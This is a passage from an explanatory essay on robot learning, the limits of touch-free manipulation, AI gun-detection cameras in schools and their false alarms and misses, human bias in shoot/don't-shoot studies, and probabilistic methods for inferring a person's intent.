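The full model did better with unfamiliar kinds of object than with familiar ones, so the two tests were probably not equally hard, and comparing results down each column is more useful. Without web data, the robot handled familiar objects as well as the full model did but more often reached for the wrong unfamiliar one. The loss was mainly in recognition, since those objects appeared in the web data but people had never shown them to the robot. Without data from other robots, both recognition and movement got worse. The company also found that after training in about 100 different places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home.

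Models such as π0.5 handled new rooms much better than new tasks. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), a study of how these models generalise, π0.5 succeeded at an average of only 24 per cent of benchmark tasks that it hadn't trained on. Even on tasks it had trained on, its results ranged from always taking meat off a grill to never fitting a piece onto a square peg.

Other groups have found the same sensitivity to unfamiliar conditions. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) reports that the success rates of two smaller models, ACT and TinyVLA, fell almost to zero when researchers changed the background and added irrelevant objects. In the household tests for *HEIR* (November 2026), freely available models failed so often without further training that the researchers saw no point in scoring them. After training on the project's data, three models succeeded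 in 68, 60 and 37 per cent of 60 attempts to pick things up and put them somewhere, with π0.5 scoring lowest. The robots and tasks differed from Physical Intelligence's, so its score doesn't contradict the company's results, but it shows that a success rate from one kitchen doesn't guarantee a similar rate in another.

Newer models have made progress on new tasks. For *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had demonstrated. The company found only two of its own recordings in which a robot had closed an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and those spoken instructions were then enough to train it to work alone. Success rates for π0.7 are often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks and around 60 to 80 per cent on new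 ones. It is also better than its predecessors at following instructions that involve relations between objects, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". The older models could pick up the grapes when told to, but often failed when they had to work out which fruit the instruction meant.

Google DeepMind's results are similarly uneven. According to Innovation Post, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but screwed one in 36 per cent of the time. It picked things up from a shelf in 76 per cent of attempts and from the floor in 46 per cent. In November, Parada (2026) announced a successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), it worked faster than earlier versions and succeeded 30 to 100 per cent more often, depending on the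 task. In a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoids took loose metal brackets out of bins and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed, with 96 per cent success.

Carolina Parada, who leads Google DeepMind's robotics work, acknowledges that developers have to choose between high accuracy in particular situations and a wide range of tasks. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expects the last 4 per cent to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The model also runs on distant servers, so the robot receives its commands after a delay.

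### Brooks's case for touch

In September 2025 Brooks argued that humanoids would not learn to use their hands well from video. He was writing mainly about Figure and Tesla, which planned to train robots on videos of people doing chores. They reasoned that learning from huge amounts of data had worked for speech, pictures and text, so it should work for hands.

Brooks replied that those successes depended on earlier inventions for recording the information that matters. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Cameras and writing likewise preserve what a person elsewhere needs in order to see or read. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. Yet a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one broad class, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. A video of a hand shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press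 or whether an object is starting to slip.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles, drops a match and takes about four times as long. The films show that touch helps a great deal, though she could still light the match with numb fingertips. However, she could feel forces in the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with working fingertips, while a robot that learns from film has neither advantage.

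Brooks also doubted that the robots should be learning to convert what their sensors register at each moment directly into a movement, as most do. He suspected that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He predicted that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Brooks discloses that he has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

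Some of the best evidence against him comes from a test designed by his colleague Benjie Holson. Holson proposed fifteen household tasks that he thought would require better hands and a sense of touch, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had done eleven of them with cameras alone. A camera on the wrist can see the rubber fingers bend and the bread squash under the knife, which gives the model a rough measure of force. Holson admitted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" such robots. He cut his estimate of how far away useful home robots were from at least fifteen years to at least six.

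Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes these results more modestly than the headlines did. The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for them, one because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. Holson also warns that the same robot might fail with a different table or sock, or under different lighting.

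The results refute the idea that a robot needs touch sensors to spread peanut butter. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's main criticism, which concerns training robots on film of human hands. People had steered these robots through the tasks, so the training data included the robots' own movements as well as pictures, and film of human hands has no such record. Physical Intelligence has also studied whether robots can learn from such film. Its list of releases includes work from December 2025 that describes this ability emerging as models scale up. The training for Gemini Robotics 2.5, however, included touch data from 5,000 hours of robots handling objects, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). DeepMind evidently thinks touch is worth recording, and Brooks may turn out to be right that it helps but wrong about how far robots can get with cameras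 alone.

### Power, data or both

The network of 2012 makes it possible to put numbers on the old argument between Moravec and McCarthy. To recognise one picture, it does roughly 700 million multiplications and as many additions, or 1.4 billion operations. If a robot's computer of the 1980s could do a million operations a second, it would have needed

1.4 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁶ = 1,400 seconds,

or about 23 minutes. The true time would have been longer, because each multiplication took several instructions and the 60 million weights would not have fitted in the computer's memory. Still, McCarthy was right that a slow machine could have recognised a cup over a weekend, if someone had given it the right program.

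Finding that program was another matter. Training takes about three times as many operations per picture, because the network also has to calculate its corrections. With 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes, the total is

3 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The same 1980s computer would have needed more than 14,000 years to do what the two graphics cards did in under a week. The cards were about a million times as fast. This supports Moravec's 1976 suggestion that more computing power would help researchers find out which methods worked.

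Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to see in real time was also good. At ten pictures a second, the trained network needs about 14 billion operations a second, close to the 10 billion instructions a second (10,000 MIPS) he thought a robot would need to find solid objects in clutter. The match is partly luck, since the network only labelled pictures and didn't locate anything in them, and later networks vary widely in size.

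Faster computers would have achieved little without labelled photographs. Fukushima had the basic network design by 1979, and backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, but nobody then had a million labelled pictures or an affordable way to get them. The web later supplied the pictures, and people were paid small sums online to label them. The evidence suggests that recognising everyday objects required both faster computers and more labelled examples.

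For movement, the shortage of data is now easier to see than the shortage of computing power. Physical Intelligence took a vision-language model trained on the web but not on robot data, and gave it the same demonstrations of household tasks as its own robot-trained model. It completed none of the tasks and got 9 per cent of the way through them on average, compared with 72 per cent for the robot-trained model. The company therefore interprets Moravec's paradox as a problem of missing data. People have put billions of photographs online, but nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and no one can explain it. Robot companies have to record this themselves by steering robots through each task hundreds of times, and Holson estimates that each step towards coping with new conditions takes about ten times as much data.

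## 2018 to 2026: cameras that look for guns

Companies could train object detectors to find guns long before robots could clean a kitchen, because the web is full of pictures of guns, while photographs don't record the forces a hand applies when it scrubs a pan. Most schools already had the cameras, and demand grew after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* lists Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes as the main suppliers. Omnilert's software runs in more than 600 schools.

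These systems attempt the first four of the eight judgments in ED-209's order, from finding a person to matching a gun to the person holding it. People still have to decide whether an armed person means harm.

### From a frame to a police car

Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert in 2023 and had it in every school by the following spring. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, and Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describe what is supposed to happen there:

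1. The software examines frames from the security cameras. A detector that has learned from labelled examples marks anything resembling a gun and gives it a score.
2. If the score reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image.
3. If they think it could show a gun, they send it to the district's safety office. Some principals and police officers get a copy for information.
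4. The safety office confirms the alert or cancels it.
5. If the office confirms it, it calls the police.

All this has to be quick. In a press release, Omnilert advertises that its software identifies a gun in a fraction of a second, that a person can check the image in as little as three seconds, and that the response can start two seconds later. It also advertises that one ordinary graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4060, can handle 55 high-definition cameras at 15 frames a second, which is

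55 × 15 = 825 frames a second.

The card can do roughly 15 trillion operations a second at standard precision, which allows at most about 18 billion per frame. The image-recognition network of 2012 used 1.4 billion on a picture with about a fortieth as many pixels as one of these frames. The card could do several times as many operations with less precise arithmetic, but a detector that processes video from 55 cameras on one cheap card still has to be small.

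Omnilert prefers false alarms to missed guns. Its system sends people anything that could be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", according to a statement in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

### Guns in research collections

Roberto Olmos, Siham Tabik and Francisco Herrera of the University of Granada published an early pistol detector in 2018. They trained a network on about 3,000 pictures and tested it on 608 others, half of which contained a pistol. It found all 304 pistols but raised a false alarm on 57 of the 304 pictures without one. They then set it to raise an alarm only after five detections in a row, and it did so in 27 of 30 video scenes.

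Later detectors did better at telling guns from other things that people hold. In 2021 Bhatti, Khan, Aslam and Fiaz gave theirs a second category to learn, "not pistol", filled with wallets, phones and selfie sticks. It reached an average precision of about 92 per cent. (Average precision combines how many of the guns a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right, across all thresholds.)

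Guns are harder to detect in a school than in these collections, mostly because they are farther from the camera. In a web photograph or a film still, the pistol often fills much of the picture. With the wide-angle camera in the earlier example, a pistol spans about 10 pixels at 20 metres and 5 at 40 metres. For the 2020 paper *Real-time gun detection in CCTV: An open problem*, researchers in Seville filmed a mock attack with a university's own security cameras. Small objects were a large part of the difficulty.

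Moving guns also blur. Suppose a camera in a dim corridor collects light for a thirtieth of a second while a hand swings a pistol at three metres a second. The pistol travels 10 centimetres, half its length, during the exposure, and its outline smears into the background.

A pistol is also hard to recognise because the hand covers the grip and often the trigger, the parts that best distinguish it from a phone. One remedy is to combine the weapon's appearance with the person's pose, which Jesús Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues reported in 2021 improved average precision by 4 to 19 percentage points. Omnilert advertises that its software looks for "physical behavior consistent with gun violence" as well as for the gun. But a posture typical of holding a gun then counts as evidence of one even if the hand is holding something else.

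Test scores can also be too high. If researchers randomly split the frames of one video between training and testing, they test the detector on images almost identical to those it learned from. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

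### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, waiting for a lift home after football practice. Allen was eating Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him as holding a gun, with a score of 90 per cent according to the lawsuit the four later filed. One of the company's reviewers approved the image and sent it on.

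| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

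The dispatch time comes from the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, and the other times come from the school district.

At least six police cars came. According to the account of the lawsuit in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), officers, several with guns drawn, ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun. As they left, one officer thanked the boys for not running, because "that would have been a real problem". Officers who believed Allen was armed might have taken running as a sign of guilt or danger, so their mistake about the object could easily have led them to misjudge his intent.

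Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the alert and rejected the popular account that a computer simply mistook a blue bag for a gun. The Baltimore Banner reported that the investigators attributed the alert to Allen's "hand movement, including its position and angle". He was holding something near his hip, slightly tilted and sticking out a little beyond his fingers. Omnilert's spokesman had blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Both explanations may be right, since a detector scores the whole pattern at once. Somebody would have to run the software again with a duller bag, or with the same bag at another angle, to separate them.

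People disagreed about the image too. The spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that it still looked like a gun to most people, even once they knew it wasn't one. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." The officials who cancelled the alert also recognised the bag, according to the complaint.

The false alert lasted about two minutes. The police came because of a second failure, which was in communication rather than vision. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The cancellation went out as a text message, but the principal was looking at the video on a phone and had enlarged the image, which the inspector general thought could cause a user to overlook the message. According to the complaint, the principal then sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer. The picture that reached the precinct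 therefore didn't show that the alert had been cancelled.

One explanation for ED-209's countdown was that nothing in its program made it check its condition again. The procedure at Kenwood had the same gap. Requiring the dispatcher to confirm that an alert was still active before sending a car would have stopped the response, whatever the detector had mistaken for a gun. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The report recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year.

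Charles County, another Maryland district that uses the same software, sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of security, Jason Stoddard, explained, "Principals are not security experts." He also said the district had had no false positives. But he described contacting parents when the system flagged children with toy guns, so he evidently doesn't count flagging a toy as an error.

The officials and the company defended the technology at first. "The program did what it was supposed to do," the Baltimore County superintendent said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, meaning that it had alerted people to check, which fairly describes the first two minutes of the incident.

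The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students allege unlawful searches and negligence, and want a court to bar the county's schools from using such systems until they have proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Omnilert apologised for the boys' fear, said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", and promised to answer the complaint in court.

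A few weeks after Kenwood, in December 2025, ZeroEyes' system flagged a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The student carrying it wore a military costume for a themed day and was holding it like a rifle. A human reviewer passed the alert on, the school locked down and police came. ZeroEyes defended the decision, saying its staff would rather be safe than sorry. In both cases the first person to check the alert made the same mistake as the software, so a human reviewer is not an independent safeguard if the picture is misleading enough.

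### What 96 per cent and 1 per cent mean

The inspector general also published two figures that are easy to misread, and Matthews explains what each one measures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify the police. So out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than 4 required notifying the police.

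The lawsuit alleges on this basis that more than 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported this as the inspector general's finding. The conclusion doesn't follow, because some alerts showed replica guns and others showed objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a replica is false if the system is meant to flag people carrying real guns, but correct if it is meant to flag people carrying something that looks like a gun.

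The figures don't show that the system is accurate, either. A high filtering rate means that people dismissed most of what the software flagged. Neither percentage includes guns that the software never flagged, so neither shows how often it misses one.

### Three hundred million judgments a day

False alarms are hard to avoid because the cameras examine so many scenes with no gun in them. As an illustration, suppose 7,000 cameras, about the number Baltimore County gives for its system, each judge one frame a second for 12 hours a day:

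7,000 × 3,600 × 12 = 302,400,000 judgments.

If the software wrongly detects a gun in only one frame in 100 million, it raises about three false alarms a day. At the Granada detector's rate of 57 in 304, it would raise about 57 million false alarms a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras rather than 7,000, which would increase both figures by about a third.

The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. If these are the alerts that reached the district, and they are the 4 per cent left after Omnilert's filtering, the software flags about 300 objects a day (12 ÷ 0.04). That would be one for every million judgments in the illustration.

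Because guns are so rare at schools, the 90 per cent score at Kenwood didn't mean that nine in ten such alerts are real. Suppose the detector had learned from pictures of which half showed guns, and that on those pictures a score of 90 per cent was right nine times in ten. Such an image would be nine times as likely to come from a gun as from something else. If one in 10,000 people holding something outside a school is holding a gun, the odds after the alert are

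(1 ÷ 9,999) × 9 ≈ 1 to 1,100,

and the alert is almost certainly false. Omnilert has not said what its score means in practice, so these numbers only illustrate the method.

The illustration also wrongly treats each frame as an independent test. Someone who holds a bag at an awkward angle for ten seconds produces ten nearly identical frames, and a detector that misclassifies one will probably misclassify them all. The mistakes therefore come in bunches, and the software can report each bunch once. This also makes the Granada group's precaution of waiting for five detections in a row less effective. If each frame had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, five in a row would happen once in 10 billion tries, but it can easily happen when all five frames show the same motionless bag.

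### Guns the systems missed

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student walked into the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, with a pistol. Omnilert's software was running but raised no alert before he started shooting. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another, and then killed himself.

The explanations differ. A district spokesman said in Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) that the gunman was too far from the camera. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. The company later told Undark that the gunman had not drawn it in view of any camera running the software. If distance was the problem, a sharper camera or a better detector might have helped. No improvement in recognition could have detected a gun that was out of view,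 though running the software on more cameras might have.

In May 2026, a student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. Omnilert responded by blaming the district's choice of cameras. It pointed out that the same camera had raised an alert when police officers drew their guns afterwards, as WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting. Now he's suing the company* reported. That alert is decent evidence that the detector could recognise a pistol in that cafeteria, although the people it correctly detected as armed were not the threat.

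Even if the software had seen the gunman draw, it would have had little time. At Omnilert's advertised speed, the response starts about five seconds after the gun appears, and the shooting was over in 17 seconds. A system like this can give much more warning when someone carries a rifle across a car park. Omnilert notes that the gunmen at Uvalde and Sandy Hook, two of the worst American school shootings, were outside and visible on camera.

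Days after the shooting, the district tried out Evolv's scanners at Antioch, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. The scanners stand at the entrance and use electromagnetic sensors to look for hidden weapons, so the gun doesn't have to be visible, as it does for a camera. But in 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through one in his backpack and later attacked a classmate with it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the school then made the scanners more sensitive to catch knives, and about half of the people scanned set off false alarms.

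The FTC accused Evolv of deceptively advertising how reliably its scanners detected weapons. A settlement in November 2024 required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company replied that the case concerned its past marketing, not whether its scanners were useful.

Baltimore's city schools, a separate district from the county's, have a base-rate problem with these scanners. About 14,000 students pass through them each morning and roughly 30 per cent set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things such as laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in part of the next. School officials think this shows that the scanners deter people from bringing weapons, which is possible, but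 the result would be the same if few students had ever brought one or if the scanners had missed some.

The systems do find real guns. In January 2025, an Evolv scanner led to the arrest of a student with a loaded gun in his backpack. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's AI detection system identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes says its system has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total includes fakes. A detection rate can't be calculated from these counts without the number of guns the systems missed. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in real settings such as schools.

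### People also mistake phones for guns

Each of these systems relies on people to correct its mistakes, and people are not very good at this under pressure. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), the psychologist Keith Payne showed students a Black or a white face for a fifth of a second, then a handgun or a hand tool for another fifth. They pressed one key for a gun and another for a tool. With no time limit, they made few mistakes but recognised guns faster after a Black face. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns about 37 per cent of the time after a Black face and 31 per cent after a white one.

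Joshua Correll and colleagues turned the task into a simple video game in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). A man appeared in an ordinary scene, such as a park or a railway station, holding either a gun or something harmless like a phone, a wallet or a drink can. Players had to choose "shoot" or "don't shoot". In the version with a limit of about 0.6 seconds, they made roughly these errors:

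| | Black man | White man |
|---|---|---|
| Shot him when he was unarmed | 16% | 12% |
| Did not shoot when he was armed | 7% | 12% |

Players could tell a gun from a phone about equally well whether the man holding it was Black or white. But they needed less evidence to shoot a Black man, which produced more false positives and fewer false negatives. Black players showed about the same bias as white ones, so Correll's group suspected that knowing the stereotype of the dangerous Black man was enough to cause the bias, even in people who didn't believe the stereotype.

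In 2007 Correll's group found that police officers were faster and more accurate than other people. The officers' reaction times showed a racial bias, but their decisions to shoot showed much less. A 2015 analysis of 42 studies by Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin confirmed a lower threshold for shooting Black targets, but the average effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Lois James and colleagues (2016) found the opposite bias when they put 80 officers in a realistic simulator with life-sized video. The officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects and were less likely to shoot unarmed ones. The bias is therefore well supported in quick button-pressing tasks, but it is much less clear how it carries over to police officers on the street.

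These error rates also can't be compared fairly with a camera's, because half of the men in Correll's game were armed and every picture forced a difficult choice, whereas most frames from a school camera show an empty corridor. Human reviewers have seconds to decide, rather than half a second, but they rarely see a real gun, and people miss rare targets more often. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of images of umbrellas might therefore also dismiss one of a rifle.

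Allen's grandfather asked whether race had played a part at Kenwood, both in the software and in the principal's decision to report the boys. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which considers objects and movement, not a person's race. That is weak evidence of fairness, because a program with no information about race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if a dark object is harder to see against dark skin in poor light. To settle the question, an investigator would have to compare false-alarm rates for Black and white students doing the same things. The experiments make it reasonable to ask about the principal, but they can't show what one person was thinking.

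### Would a larger model do better?

Kenwood and Antioch tested small, fast detectors, and the academic tests also used networks that are small by the standards of 2026. A vision-language model takes far more computing. One with 7 billion weights does about two operations per weight for each piece of its input, so if it divides a picture into 1,000 pieces, it needs

2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹³ operations.

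That is nearly all the computation the RTX 4060 can do in a second at standard precision, so the card would process about one frame a second instead of 825. The leading models are probably much larger than this.

However, the large model doesn't need to run on every frame. If the small detector flags about 300 objects a day across a county, a large model could check each one, along with the video from before and after. It might have detected that Allen had been eating from the bag in his hand for the previous few minutes, or that the supposed rifle in Florida had the keys of a clarinet. A fair test would run both kinds of program on the same school footage, with guns that are small, blurred and half hidden, and count misses as well as false alarms. Outsiders could not test even the Kenwood image, because Omnilert declined to release it, citing its privacy policy.

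A large model that checks only what the small detector has flagged can remove false alarms but cannot find guns the detector missed. To find those, a school would have to run the large model on unflagged footage too, which would cost thousands of times as much, and even then it could find only guns visible to the camera.

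## Inferring what a person intends: from plan recognition to video models

Even a perfect gun detector can only detect that a man is holding a gun. If he then lowers his arm, he may be obeying an order to disarm, resting before he aims again, or passing the gun to someone beside him. These movements can look identical for the first half-second, so a sharper camera wouldn't help tell them apart. An observer has to infer the man's intent from context, such as what he did before, who is next to him, and whether anyone has just shouted at him.

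### What people read into moving triangles

People readily make such inferences, even about pieces of cardboard. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduates a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. When the students wrote down what had happened, 33 described living things, nearly always people. The other student described only shapes, but she too was calling the large triangle "he" by the end.

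A second group of 36 answered questions about the characters. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for safety. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, eleven thought the large triangle was simply a bully, and one saw an angry mother who wanted to punish her two children for coming home late.

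Heider and Simmel concluded that nobody can "read off the motivation from the movements themselves". The disc and the large triangle both enter the house, but viewers mostly thought the disc was hiding, because a fight was going on outside, and that the triangle was pursuing it, because a chase came next. When one shape follows another, either the one behind is chasing or the one in front is leading. Nearly all viewers saw a chase, because the large triangle at the back had already won a fight. Heider and Simmel then showed a third group the film backwards, so that the large triangle was in front. Only nine viewers made clear which shapes were causing this movement. Four saw the others chasing the triangle, and five saw it leading them.

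The film shows how quickly people assign motives, but not how accurate they are, because cardboard has no motives.

### Matching actions to a library of plans

Early programs for inferring a person's aims relied on logic. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) describes a program that starts from a library of plans, each broken into steps. The program looks for plans that include the actions it has observed, and assumes the person is following as few plans as possible.

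Suppose the library contains four plans: hunting (get a gun and go to the woods), hiking (go to the woods), robbing a bank (get a gun and go to the bank) and cashing a cheque (go to the bank). If a man gets a gun, the program infers that he plans to hunt or to rob a bank. If he then goes to the bank, it infers robbery, because that one plan explains both actions. He might instead be a hunter who needs cash, but the program rejects this explanation because it requires two plans, even though such hunters are presumably much more common than bank robbers.

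The program makes this mistake because it has no information about how common each plan is. Researchers added probabilities in the early 1990s, but somebody still had to write the library, and a program cannot recognise a plan that isn't in it.

It also matters whether the person wants the observer to understand. In *Plan Recognition*, Kautz distinguishes "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that people are acting in a way that makes their aims clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer can't. A man who obeys an order to drop his gun usually wants everyone to see him do it, so he is likely to move slowly and keep his hands in view. This makes his intent easier to infer, unless he is faking surrender.

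### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, replaced the library with a general assumption, which is that people tend to choose efficient ways to reach their goals. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would best explain them:

P(goal given actions) ∝ P(actions given goal) × P(goal).

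P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person did anything. P(actions given goal) is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the person had that goal. The program multiplies the two for each goal, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihoods, the program works out the cost of reaching each goal by each route. It assumes that people usually take the cheapest route but sometimes don't:

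P(action given goal) ∝ e^(−β × expected cost),

where β controls how reliably people choose well. With β = 2, a step that leads to the goal at a cost of 5 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one that leads there at a cost of 6.

Baker and his colleagues tested this on 16 people, who watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. If the dot went around the wall when the gap would have been a shortcut to B, they thought B was unlikely. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds. The probabilities from the best version of the program shifted in the same way and had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings.

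That version allowed the dot's goal to change occasionally. A version with one fixed goal scored only 0.82. In a second experiment, viewers saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal version fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal version still reached 0.95. A robot guard would also need to allow for changing goals, because a man who was aiming a gun five seconds ago may have decided to give up.

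The maze made the task easy, however, because viewers knew all the possible goals and could see every obstacle, and the task involved no deception. The correlations also measure agreement with people's opinions, which is a weaker test than checking against what somebody actually wanted.

### An armed man lowers his arm

The same formula can be applied to the man with the gun, using invented numbers. Before he moves, the program gives a probability of 0.6 that he is complying, 0.3 that he is preparing to aim again, and 0.1 that he is passing the gun on. He lowers his arm and then throws the gun away.

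| | Complying | Preparing to aim again | Passing the gun on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of lowering the arm | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Probability after the arm lowers | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of then throwing the gun away | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the throw | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The three products add up to 0.69, so the probability of compliance after the first movement is 0.54 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.78. The throw raises it to 0.96, because a man who wanted to aim again would hardly ever throw his gun away.

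The camera might instead miss the throw. If the program treats this as no new evidence, the probability of compliance stays at 0.78. But if the program assumes from the missing detection that he kept the gun, it uses the likelihoods of keeping it, which are 0.5, 0.95 and 0.9. The probability of compliance then falls to 0.66, and the probability that he is about to aim again rises to 0.21. A more careful program would allow for the detector's errors, and if the detector misses three throws in ten, it would put the probability of compliance at 0.71. A robot that stands down only at 0.9 would have done so if it had detected the throw, but it does not in any of these three cases, although the man has behaved in the same way.

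The result also depends on the priors. A designer could base them on how earlier encounters with armed people ended, but would have to choose which encounters to count, because armed robberies, family quarrels and demonstrations in a boardroom would give different numbers. With priors of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the probability of compliance reaches only 0.40 after the arm lowers and 0.85 after the throw. The robot would still not stand down, even though it had detected everything correctly and the man had done what it asked. Priors can also build in prejudice. The players in Joshua Correll's shooting game needed less evidence to shoot a Black man, and a program would do the same if its designer gave Black men a higher prior for violence.

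The formula can't correct an incomplete list of aims either. If the man throws the gun away to draw a second one, none of the three columns describes his aim. That aim has a probability of zero from the start, and no later evidence can raise it.

### Predicting who will step into the road

Inverse planning needs someone to list the goals and work out the costs. A neural network can instead learn from examples which movements tend to come before which events. Researchers have tested this extensively on pedestrians, because a self-driving car should start braking before someone steps into the road. They mostly use two collections of video filmed from cars. JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips from North America and Europe. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) is larger, but was filmed entirely in Toronto in clear weather.

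In the usual test, a program watches a pedestrian for about half a second and predicts whether that person will start to cross one to two seconds later. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 to 28 metres in that time. Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, describe one of the most accurate programs. It predicts the pedestrian's path for the next two seconds, then combines that path with the car's speed, the images, and the positions of the road and nearby people and vehicles. It was right 93 per cent of the time on the PIE dataset and 89 per cent on the JAAD dataset.

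These figures are less impressive given the base rates. PIE has 2.5 people who don't cross for each one who does, according to *Pedestrian Action Anticipation using Contextual Feature Fusion in Stacked RNNs* (2020), so a program that always answered "no" would be right 71 per cent of the time. On JAAD, where about a fifth of the cases are crossings, it would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Landry and Akhloufi's program found 82 per cent of the crossings in JAAD, but about a third of the crossings it predicted didn't happen.

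The programs also depend heavily on the collection they learned from. When Landry and Akhloufi trained a single version on both collections, it found only 62 per cent of the crossings in JAAD. An older program's accuracy on JAAD fell from 83 to 20 per cent because it predicted that everyone would cross. Part of the decline came from leaving out the car's exact speed, which JAAD doesn't record.

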